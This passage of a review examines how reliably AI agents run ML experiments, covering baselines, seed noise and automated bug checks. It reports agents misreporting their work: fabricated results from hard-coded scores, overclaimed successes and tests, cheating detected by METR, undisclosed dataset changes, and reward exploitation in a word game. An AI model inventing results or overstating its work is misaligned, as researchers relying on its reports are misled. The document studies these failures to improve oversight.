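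These conclusions are more precise than the data allow. Each setting had one completed run, and the test had only 30 problems. In the first four runs, the same model scored 48.3, 41.7, 38.3 and 41.7 before training. Sampling alone therefore gives a standard deviation of about 4 points for a single score, and would give about 6 for the difference between two scores. Batch size 16 beat 8 and 32 by 1.7 points, which is well within that noise. The gap of nearly 17 points between batch sizes 1 and 16 is probably real.

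It is less clear why the small batches did worse. Every run had 60 training steps, a limit the researcher had set, so a run with batch size 16 processed 16 times as many problems as one with batch size 1. The small batches may have done worse because the model saw less data. The leader instead attributed the result to the unstable training signal that small batches give, and did not address the difference in data. A longer response limit may also help because the test cuts off fewer answers, regardless of what the model learned. Repeating runs with new seeds and comparing batch sizes on equal amounts of data would have been more informative than testing another batch size.

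A second case from Fu and colleagues involves a faulty reward. A coding agent built a complete training program for a word-guessing game from a written description, and the average reward rose from 0.73 to 0.96 without human help. The reward curve looked healthy throughout, but people then read the games and found that the players mostly copied or paraphrased one another. After a short patch that penalised copying, the reward started at −0.10 and took about 90 steps to reach 0.90. The software had no built-in protection against such exploits.

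### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies report far more agent-led work but give much less detail about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could now handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. Such work includes routine sweeps and ablations.

An agent can do most of the work and still produce invalid results. Agents led almost all of the search in Li's campaign, but most of its experiments had faulty scores.

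Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI systems went from about 20% to near-perfect results in 15 months on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The benchmark is unrelated to nanochat's CORE score. Reproducing results is useful practice for running experiments, but a model can reproduce a published number without noticing a bug in the code that produced it.

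Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is closer to what an agent does in a sweep, though difficult points in a project may not be typical of routine tuning.

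The amount of code written is a poor measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimates from this that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it.

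OpenAI's best-known example is a single training job, in which a researcher asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's newest model, to post-train a smaller model called Luna. According to The Decoder, the researcher used a short prompt to tell Sol to find suitable training settings, choose processors, start the training script and check that it was running correctly. One OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

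Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed, because Sol's own post-training had used it. Sol's task was to adapt this configuration, which people had already tested, to Luna and run the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. The Decoder's account does not compare Sol's settings with any that a person chose, so readers cannot tell how well Sol tuned them.

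OpenAI also reported that the share of computing power it devotes to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months, and that agents' token use grew about 22-fold. The company acknowledges that these figures do not directly measure research progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Outside testing gives a reason to be careful with work that Sol checks itself. METR (2026) tested Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended so heavily on how it counted the cheating attempts that it was difficult to settle on a figure. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, so the account was not fully independent.

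Neither company has published how often people later find that an agent's experiment was wrong, the figure that would matter most for unattended sweeps and ablations. To calculate it, someone would have to recheck a random sample of finished experiments, including those whose results looked normal. Li's count of affected experiments comes close for one project, but it exists only because people happened to find the bugs.

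## Audits of baselines and of studies run by agents

Outside researchers have audited some completed agent-run studies by checking their code, settings and logs. The natural comparison is with human research, which doesn't set an especially high standard. People also misconfigure baselines, sometimes badly enough to account for most of a reported gain.

### How people end up with weak baselines

Researchers usually weaken a baseline by accident, most often by tuning it less than their own method. A team might spend weeks on the new method and an afternoon on the baseline. It may also reuse settings from an earlier paper that were chosen for a different model or dataset. If the original code is missing or won't run, the team has to rewrite the baseline from its description, and a bug in the rewrite can lower its score.

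The best measurement of the damage comes from research on optimizers. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers have claimed that a replacement is 1.4 to 2 times as fast, meaning that AdamW needs about 1.4 to 2 times as much training to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and tuned each optimizer separately. The fastest ones, including Muon and SOAP, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

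On small models, the difference between the claimed factor of 2 and the measured 1.4 probably comes mostly from better settings for AdamW. AdamW was carefully tuned at every size, so the further drop from 1.4 to 1.1 on larger models comes from scale. Even a team that tunes its baseline perfectly on a small model can therefore overstate the gain on a large one.

Several papers had copied AdamW's settings from the published GPT-3 recipe, and the learning rate caused much of the harm. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only this setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A paper that used the untuned recipe as its baseline could have reported a twofold speed-up for an optimizer no better than tuned AdamW.

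Giving two methods the same hyperparameters does not make a comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW usually does well with 0.1, so a comparison at 0.1 puts Lion at a disadvantage. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a sweep that stops runs early could pick the wrong one.

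Unequal tuning biases a comparison toward the method that was tuned more. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, agents tried some new optimizers at poor learning rates and dropped them before tuning, which favoured the existing method.

### How the search space can decide the winner

Two methods can get the same number of trials and still not get a fair comparison. Suppose the film-review team compares two classifiers, J and K, at three learning rates and finds these validation accuracies:

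| Learning rate | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 92.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.00003 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| 0.0001 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

J wins by 0.4 points if the search space ends at 0.00003, but K wins by 0.5 points if it extends to 0.0001. The team could publish either result without misreporting anything.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, argue that this is a general weakness of comparisons based on sweeps. One of their examples is Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. At each step, Adam changes a weight by

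−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Most people leave ε at its tiny default. But if ε is much larger than √v, the change is close to −(η/ε) · m, which is the update rule of an older optimizer, gradient descent with momentum. A search space that allows large values of ε, with learning rates to match, therefore contains the older method as a special case. A thorough search of that space can't leave Adam clearly behind. With ε fixed at a small value, the older method can win, as it did in a well-known comparison on images.

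Cooper and colleagues consider a conclusion trustworthy if an adversary with a limited computing budget, free to choose any search settings, could not have reached the opposite one. They proved that random search meets this standard when it is modified to draw a conclusion only if repeated searches support it. The guarantee covers a limited family of search spaces, which someone still has to choose.

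An agent that picks its own ranges can easily end up with different search spaces for a new method and its baseline. Google advises widening a range when the best trial lies near its edge. The agent may do this for the new method, whose results it is studying closely, but not for the baseline, and each decision will look reasonable in the log.

### Baselines rebuilt from a published description

Reimplementing a method from its paper is difficult for people as well. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites a long replication effort, published by Raff in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. A careful person who rebuilds a baseline may therefore fail about a third of the time.

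RECLAIM tests agents on 100 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, such as 79.42% accuracy on one set of images, and set a tolerance and a computing budget. They ran each of four agents once on each paper. A separate language model graded the logs and outputs rather than the agents' reports, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

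| What the papers' authors released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The 15% is not directly comparable with Raff's 64% because the two efforts used different papers and different criteria for success. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out agents based on Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so stronger agents might do better.

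How the runs failed is more informative about baselines. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but fell short of the published result. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how many of those 76 fell short because of the random seed or the hardware. If an agent used one of these programs as its baseline, it would compare its new method against a score that was too low.

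In the successful runs, agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper before spending computing time on it. This check takes few resources, but it works only if a comparable published figure exists. Agents also can't always rely on released files, because for seven papers the model's documentation or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper.

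The agents' reports of success were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but the audit found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget, so lack of computing power was rarely the obstacle.

### What a matched baseline can and cannot fix

When the original code does run, researchers can rerun it as the baseline instead of relying on published numbers. In AI4AI-Bench, an agent has four hours to improve the training code of a research project. Chi and colleagues then run the agent's code from the beginning for up to 12 hours on one processor and score the result with a fixed program that the agent never sees. They run the project's original code with the same processor, time limit and scoring program, so the agent's version can't score higher because of faster hardware or an easier test.

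Under these conditions, 124 of 290 attempts scored lower than the agent's starting code, including 19 that produced no usable model. Against a weaker baseline, some of the other 105 might have looked like improvements.

Chi and colleagues describe this as the strictest comparison available, but it equalises only the final run. The agent had four hours to try ideas and measure them on a quick test, while nobody spent that time tuning the original code. A stricter baseline would give a sweep algorithm the same four hours to search the original program's hyperparameters, much as *Automating ML for Science* did when it restricted an agent to tuning.

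Programs with the same time limit can also use different amounts of it. One task starts from a program that removes about 70% of a language model's weights in a single pass and does no training afterwards. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is 53.4. One agent added two rounds of training after the removal step and lowered the perplexity to about 13. Some of that gain probably came from the added training itself rather than from a better way of choosing which weights to remove. The same problem could affect other tasks, because 253 of the 263 submissions that changed anything altered the length of training or how often the program saved the model.

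Each attempt had only one final run, so seed noise also remains. On a task that trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the original code scored 43.6% on competition mathematics, and 17 of the 25 attempts that produced a score were within about one point of that. The test has only 60 questions, with 32 sampled answers each, so random variation in the answers alone could reverse many of these comparisons. A matched baseline removes systematic advantages, but the experimenter still has to repeat the runs.

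### Agent-written papers and the files behind them

AI4AI-Bench supplied the baseline and did the final scoring, but an agent that conducts a whole study does both itself and also writes the paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, examined 117 such studies. They gave three agents short guidelines and a topic from one of 13 fields of computer science, and each agent produced 39 papers. Two of the researchers then compared every paper with its code, logs and results files.

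The table shows the share of each agent's papers with three kinds of problem.

| Agent | Paper disagrees with the files | Underpowered experiments | Plan not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 77% | 82% | 33% |

The disagreement figures correspond to 2, 12 and 30 papers. They appear to include papers whose stated settings differed from the code, as well as papers whose numbers differed from the results. A wrong hyperparameter in the text would then count the same as an invented experiment, so the 77% is not a rate of invented results. A wrong setting is still a serious error in a sweep, because other people will reuse the settings.

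Some of the papers contained invented results. In one by Kimi Code, the program contained hard-coded benchmark scores and generated the individual "runs" by drawing random numbers around them. The results would show a believable spread between seeds even though no model had produced them. In a milder case, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs when its files covered only 20.

Zhang and colleagues called a study underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset, one model size or one random seed where the question needed several. Their own planning guideline may have contributed to this problem, because it asked for a fixed random seed shared by the new method and all baselines. Sharing a seed makes runs easier to repeat, but it doesn't remove seed noise, because the same seed can affect two programs differently.

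A plan counted as not carried out if, for instance, the code lacked a baseline named in the plan or the agent never ran a planned ablation. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, an average of 13.2 per study, but spent only 4.1 hours on each study. Claude Code planned 10.6 and spent 13 hours. Codex planned 5.7 and often described its work as a pilot study, so its reporting was accurate partly because it attempted less. Rerunning Codex on eight H100 processors gave slightly lower review scores than the original runs on one weaker processor.

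Missing baselines were common. One Claude Code paper on how data-cleaning steps affect one another closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but did not cite it or compare against it. All three agents tended to choose older baselines, even when their papers discussed newer ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kimi Code also reported results for baselines it had never run.

The audit did not check whether the baselines that did run were tuned fairly. The guidelines called for "equivalent effort", but verifying this would require counting the trials behind each number. The guidelines also gave the agents a poor idea of what ablations are for, describing the ablation table as one that "Proves every component contributes", which assumes the result before the experiment is run.

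There is also no matching figure for human papers. Zhang and colleagues compared review scores with those of human conference submissions but did not inspect the code and logs behind the human papers. Still, all three agents worked on the same topics under the same guidelines, so the large differences between them show that agents with similar tools can differ in how honestly they report.

### Good engineering and weak tests

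A smaller study shows in more detail how capable agents reach unsupported conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of language-model use for each of two unpublished research questions. The agents repaired faulty processor environments, completed hundreds of experiments and wrote scripts to reproduce their results. People had to patch one bug in the agent software, but otherwise they mainly extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing.

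The experiments were too small to support the conclusions. One project looked for a signal that new data differ from the data a tabular model was trained on. The agent tested six approaches, mostly on artificially altered data, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that such signals offered no advantage. A researcher on the original project called this a kind of "proof by example".

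The same mistake is easy to make in an ablation. Suppose augmentation really adds 0.6 points to the film-review classifier, and seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.28 points. If an agent trains each version once and accepts only differences larger than two standard errors, or about 0.8 points, it will miss the real effect about two times in three. With five seeds per version, the standard error falls from 0.40 to 0.18 points, and the agent will detect the effect about 92% of the time. A report that "augmentation has no significant effect" means little unless it also states how large an effect the test could have detected.

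The other project was about controlling a language model's personality traits. After an automated review rejected the first draft, the agent ran stronger experiments. In one of them, it gave a competing method the same training budget as its own, and the paper's main claim turned out to be wrong. The agent changed the paper to reflect this. An agent can evidently run a fair comparison and report an unwelcome result, but this one did so only after it had written a draft based on an unfair comparison.

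Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Helper agents gave the main agent false or misleading results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. It had been instructed to check their work, which may explain why the final papers were more reliable than many in ResearchArena.

Both agents used less than half of their language-model budget, although they could check it at any time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Most of the money went to trying out ideas before the agent began to test its best candidate on a larger scale. In both cases the decisive comparison got too few resources, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

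In a test with a clearer target, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not know the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, Sol's method delivered 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5's delivered 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Fable 5's figure may understate its ability, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's help with advanced AI research.

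Two newer models came closer to the human result, but they already had information about the method. Epoch AI could measure the overstatement because it had a known result for comparison. A team that asks an agent to improve the team's own model has no such reference and may have only the agent's write-up and logs.

### A baseline that received no rewards

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four earlier attempts to automate a whole study. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth became a paper at a conference for work with AI first authors, although people had to point out meaningless outputs that the agents missed.

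In one of the failures, the agents broke their baseline while testing a new training loss for Dreamer, an established method that learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. They rewrote Dreamer in a different programming library, and the new code passed zeros to the model instead of the real rewards. As a result, the part that estimates future rewards had nothing to learn from, while the part that predicts the environment kept training.

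The baseline scored 95% below published results, but the agents still compared the new loss with it. The new version also had a bug in one line of code, which stopped the loss from affecting the part of the model it was supposed to train. An evaluation agent recognised that the comparison was invalid, but only after the experiment had finished.

In another attempt, the agents planned to combine a tree search with a model of an uncertain environment. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the tree search with a simpler method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. The experiment also used only one seed. Neither the new method nor the baseline made any of the mistakes that the test counted, so the test could not distinguish them.

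The agents also invented hyperparameters while working on baselines, although the plan already specified them. Trehan and Chopra put the settings in a configuration file and mentioned it in every prompt, which helped but did not fully solve the problem. Four attempts are too few to estimate how common any of these errors are, and the models date from 2025. Newer agents are much better at writing and repairing code, but single seeds and hasty conclusions also appeared in the studies from 2026.

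### Which failures would also spoil a routine sweep

Several of these failures are specific to open-ended research. A sweep doesn't require an agent to judge whether a question is important, find a new approach after six ideas have failed, or know what a conference will accept. Overlooking a relevant published method also matters less if a person specifies the baseline. The rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are therefore weak evidence against letting agents tune a known model.

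Other failures can occur even in a routine sweep with no open question. An agent can run too few seeds, tune one version more than the other, or train models with faulty code. It can also replace a slow component with a simpler one but keep the original name, or report runs that never happened.

A fixed plan makes some of these problems easier to prevent. If a person specifies 16 trials and five final seeds for each version, an agent that stops early leaves a visible gap in the logs. The plan can also rule out unequal search spaces. It helps much less with faulty code, because a broken baseline can complete all 16 trials.

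The harm from a badly tuned baseline also depends on the purpose of the experiment. A team that only wants a good classifier can tolerate one, since a fresh test of the winning model will still show how accurate it is. But an ablation is meant to measure the difference between two versions. If the version without augmentation has the wrong learning rate, that difference is misleading, and repeating both versions with new seeds will only measure it more precisely.

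## Tests of automated checks

A fixed plan can give two methods the same number of trials and the same search space, but someone still has to check whether the code follows the plan. Software can do part of this in seconds, before a sweep begins. Other automated checks monitor the training run, compare it with a trusted program, or use a language model to review the finished study. Researchers have measured how well most of these checks work, though often on errors they had inserted themselves.

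### Cheap checks

A classifier with C classes should start with a loss near ln C, which is 0.69 for the two-class film-review classifier. A much higher starting value suggests badly scaled weights or a mistake in the loss. The expected value depends on the loss function, though. Focal loss, which many configurations in the dashcam campaign specified, multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With p = 0.5 and γ = 2, training should start near 0.25 × 0.69, or 0.17. A check that requires 0.69 from every classifier would reject correct focal loss and pass a program that ignored γ.

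Another common check trains the model on a single batch, such as 32 sentences, until the loss is close to zero. If the model can't memorise the batch, its weights probably aren't updating properly. But a model can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones, so passing this check is no evidence that the data are correct.

Training on randomly shuffled labels can expose data leakage. With nothing to learn, the film-review classifier should score about 50% on the validation set. If 20% of the validation sentences are also in the training set and the model memorises them, it will get those right and about half of the rest, scoring about 60%. The agent has to shuffle the labels in the original data file and score against the shuffled version. If it shuffles only the training labels, the model memorises random labels for the leaked sentences and the score stays at chance. The test can also miss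 a small leak, because an overlap of 2% adds only one percentage point.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a related test of two systems that carry out whole studies, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a model which had learned the true rule could score only 80% or 70%. In 4 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more. The researchers found that the system had cut down the supplied dataset or made up a new one, and that its papers sometimes failed to mention this. They found no training on test data.

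An agent can test its loading and evaluation code by rescoring a model that someone has already scored with other software and comparing the results. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that this test would reveal. A conversion script swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The matrices were square, so the program raised no error. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed the tests for stable training.

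The agent can confirm that a setting affects the computation by processing one batch twice with the same seed, changing only that setting. If it switches augmentation on, for example, the sentences that enter the model should differ. The agent should also repeat the unchanged run, because some GPU operations give slightly different results even with identical settings.

Adding padding to a sentence, or scoring it alongside other sentences, should not change a model's prediction for it. Gwardys replaced one image in a batch and compared the predictions for the others. This exposed a bug in a popular library of image models, where one model's prediction for an image depended on which other images were in its batch. The model's accuracy could therefore change with the evaluation batch size.

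### How many bugs single-batch checks find

Gwardys's library, torchtest2, runs up to 18 checks on one batch in about a second. They cover the starting loss, whether the model can overfit the batch, and whether every input affects the output. Gwardys injected 17 types of silent bug into 191 models from families not used to develop the tool.

| Method | Injected bugs found |
|---|---|
| Full torchtest2 suite | 78% |
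| Monitor that watches 100 training steps | 48% |
| Checks from an older library | 40% |
| Overfitting one batch | 22% |
| One training step without a crash | 0% |

The check that a model can overfit one batch did poorly because many silent bugs don't stop the loss from falling. A model can memorise a batch even if half of each input never reaches it. The full suite caught far more bugs, but it failed 6% of the healthy models and gave at least a warning for 23%. Some warnings concerned harmless design choices, such as layers deliberately initialised to zero.

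The 78% probably overstates what the library would catch in practice, because Gwardys had designed at least one check for each type of injected bug. Gwardys also examined 28 reproduced bugs from a programming forum, some of them crashes, and judged that only 3 were silent bugs that a test on one batch could reach. The same was true of 3 of the 18 silent training errors in a separate collection. The library flagged every one of these that Gwardys could port. Most of the others were in places that a test of a model on one batch doesn't reach, such as data preparation, metrics or communication between processors.

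### The dashcam bugs

Li's account of the dashcam campaign does not report any tests of these checks, so the table below is inferred from Li's descriptions of the four bugs.

| Bug | Checks that should catch it | Checks that would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation loaded the wrong data splits | Shuffled labels, if training clips were in the evaluation set; rescoring a model with a known score on the correct split | Starting loss; overfitting one batch; changing a setting |
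| Training ignored the choice of loss function | Changing γ; starting loss, if the check computes the value for the configured loss | Overfitting one batch; shuffled labels; rescoring a known model |
| The code always averaged over frames | Changing the pooling method | Starting loss; overfitting one batch; shuffled labels |
| Evaluation handled padding differently from training | Rescoring a known model; sending the same padded clip through both programs | Starting loss; overfitting one batch; shuffled labels |

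Overfitting one batch, perhaps the best-known of these checks, would probably have missed all four bugs. Changing one setting at a time would have been the most useful check. Testing 20 settings this way takes only about 20 extra batches, whereas the campaign ran 8,730 experiments before the first repair.

Rescoring requires a model with a trusted score on the same clips, which a new project may not have. A changed output proves only that the setting has some effect. If the code applied γ to the wrong class, the losses would still differ and the check would pass.

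### TrainCheck's learned rules

Writing a check for every possible fault takes a lot of work, so Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built a system that learns the checks from correct programs. TrainCheck works in four steps:

1. Run a few trusted training programs, such as official tutorials, and record their library calls and the changing state of the model and optimizer.
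2. Propose rules from five templates. For example, two values must stay equal, one event must happen during another, or certain calls must come in a fixed order.
3. Sort the recorded cases into those that obey each rule and those that break it, and look for a condition that separates the two groups. Discard the rule if there is none.
4. Attach a selection of the rules to a new training job and report every violation as it runs.

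An error in training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, shows why the third step matters. The training software split most layers across several processors but gave each processor a full copy of some small layers. A bug limited the size of updates on only one processor, so the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the bug for 10 days.

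The relevant rule is that copies of a weight must be equal. In the example recordings, though, 38 comparisons broke this rule for each one that obeyed it, because most weights were split, not copied. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have thrown it out. TrainCheck instead found the condition under which it always held:

if the software has not split the weight, then its values on all processors are equal.

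It learned this from a run on two processors and detected the error in a small reproduction one step after the bug took effect.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration of the fault. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradients for spikes, stalled trends or odd values together found only 2. The violated rule identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and a nearby part of the code in the other 8.

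The two bugs that TrainCheck missed would both matter in a sweep. In one, a library miscalculated the total number of training steps and stopped training early, although each step it ran was correct. An agent could then attribute a low score to the configuration when the cause was too little training. In the other, a function saved a corrupted copy of an intact model. TrainCheck does not track ordinary program variables, such as a step count, because doing so would slow the program too much.

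Jiang and colleagues measured TrainCheck's false alarms on 63 tutorial programs with no known bugs. The rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck learned from five or six similar programs and below 5% with two or three. The rate appears to be the share of rules that a correct program violates, so a job with 100 rules could still raise one or two false alarms. A faulty job can raise many more. In one case, TrainCheck used rules from a single example program and reported 100 violations. An agent would have to separate the 52 real ones from the other 48, which were irrelevant to that model.

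Checking 100 rules usually slowed runs by less than 2%, though very small models took up to 1.6 times as long. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but a team can do this in advance and reuse the rules.

The figure of 18 out of 20 also depends on good examples. Jiang and colleagues derived the rules from tutorials for the libraries that contained the errors. With five randomly chosen tutorials, TrainCheck caught an average of 76% of the errors it could detect at all. One error involved a feature that only 1 of the 15 available tutorials used.

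TrainCheck would probably have missed the dashcam campaign's γ bug, because public tutorials contain no rule that this project's γ must reach its loss function, and the training steps were otherwise normal. TrainCheck is better suited to finding misuse of common libraries than to confirming that an ablation changed the intended component.

### Training curves as evidence of a fault

*Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) tests on a larger scale whether training curves can reveal faults. The dataset contains 14,227 runs of 59 programs from Stack Overflow. Jahan repaired the programs and then inserted faults such as a poor learning rate, a wrong loss function or a different optimizer. Each run has 30 measurements for every pass through the data, including loss, accuracy, gradients and activations.

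A random forest that used data from the whole course of training reached an F1 score of 0.825 at telling faulty runs from correct ones. Labelling every run faulty would score 0.818, because 69% of the runs are faulty. The random forest's balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, was 56.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even this problem was easier than the one an agent would face. Jahan kept only faults that had a clear effect on accuracy over 15 repeated runs, so the dataset leaves out faults that shift a result slightly. Ablations often test layers, optimizers and regularization, and faults in these parts produced loss curves very close to those of correct programs. However, Jahan did not tune the detectors, and none of the programs use the transformer models behind current language models.

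*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, 2026) measured individual components instead of only the whole model. On a benchmark of 5,556 runs, detection reached F1 scores of 0.826 to 0.909, ahead of four earlier techniques. These scores aren't directly comparable with Deep4ge's, because F1 depends on the share of faulty runs. In a more practical test with 21 developers, the tool raised the share of correct repairs from 57.1% to 83.3%.

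### Comparison with a trusted program

TrainCheck learns rules that many programs share. Amazon's Plumbline instead checks each part of one training run against an independent source for the correct result, such as the model developer's own code or a separate calculation. In September and October 2026, it found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in three training frameworks and five new language models.

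Checks on individual parts found 29 of the 32 silent problems first, reading the code found two, and tests of whole training runs found one. Which method found a problem first depends partly on the order of the tests, but at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run tests.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the training code excluded the end-of-reply token from the loss, so the model never learned to end its replies. Plumbline caught this by comparing the prepared data, token by token, with the format in the official release. The problem resembles a failure that Gao and colleagues found in agents' post-training work.

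In another case, low-precision arithmetic rounded small updates away. At a learning rate of 0.000005, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in one step kept their old values, although the loss looked normal. An agent running a sweep on this code could wrongly conclude that low learning rates work badly.

For the training step itself, an exact match is too much to ask, because different programs round numbers differently. Plumbline therefore compares the gradient g from the tested program with a reference gradient r:

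relative error = ‖g − r‖ / ‖r‖

A component fails if this exceeds four times the ordinary noise. In the runs the researchers examined, correct programs reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and programs that failed because of a known defect reached at least 4.35 times. The threshold separated the two groups, but only narrowly.

Coding agents run Plumbline, but a person approves their plans and confirms each problem. The need for a reference implementation is a larger limitation for research agents. An agent can compare a standard BERT baseline with an established implementation, but there is no trusted implementation of a method the agent has just invented. The agent can still test the parts that the new method shares with an established one.

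The same approach works for the software that scores models. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, cite a bug in vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. The bug lowered one model's accuracy on a common benchmark by nearly 30% without producing an error message. Their agent runs the same prompts through the suspect program and a slower reference, then looks for the first component where the outputs differ by more than rounding can explain. It named the right component on its first attempt in 80% of cases, at a cost of about $30 per case. But it only diagnoses discrepancies that someone has already noticed, for example by rescoring a model whose correct score is known.

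### Language models as auditors

An auditor can also look for errors after an experiment has finished. Zhang and colleagues relied on people to compare 117 agent-written papers with their files, which would be slow for routine sweeps. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could do similar work. For each of four problems, they collected 100 examples with the problem and 100 without. The model was given either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

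| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

The auditor did little better using the papers than it would have by guessing, which would be right half the time. This makes sense for data leakage, since a paper can describe a correct split while the code trains on the test set.

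False alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. When given logs and code, the auditor caught 83% of the leaks. If 50 of 1,000 studies had a leak, it would flag about 42 of them along with 209 of the 950 clean studies, so only about one in six flagged studies would have a leak. The auditor could still reduce the number of studies that a person needs to read, but a system that discarded every flagged study would lose about a fifth of the clean ones.

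The examples may also have been unusually clear. Leaks were rare in the original studies, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match. Real leaks can be less obvious, for instance when two nearly identical clips have different file names. However, the auditor was a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

Luo and colleagues also found that both research systems let test scores influence which experiment they reported. They gave each system five finished experiments, then reversed the order of the test scores without changing the training or validation scores. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the experiment with the worst validation score, but after the reversal it did so in 49% of trials. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. An agent's final choice shouldn't change when only the test scores do, so a team could run the same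 test on its own agent.

### Flaws in the plan

Logs and code help with faulty execution, but an experiment can run exactly as planned and still fail to answer its question. For example, a plan to reuse the augmented classifier's settings for the plain one makes the comparison unfair, even though the rationale, "to keep everything else equal", sounds careful.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot such flaws before an experiment starts. They extracted 1,858 experiment plans from well-rated conference papers and made a flawed copy of each. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Some edits gave one method more tuning, some changed a second factor along with the one under study, and others used a metric that did not match the claim.

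Each model chose the sounder of the two plans, then chose again with the order reversed. It got credit only if it was right both times, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs. The older Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 43%, although it was right in about 66% of single comparisons, because its choice often changed with the order.

An agent that reviews its own plan has no second version to compare it with. When models rated each plan separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the sound plan higher in 68.8% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so these ratings are a weak filter for deciding which experiments to run.

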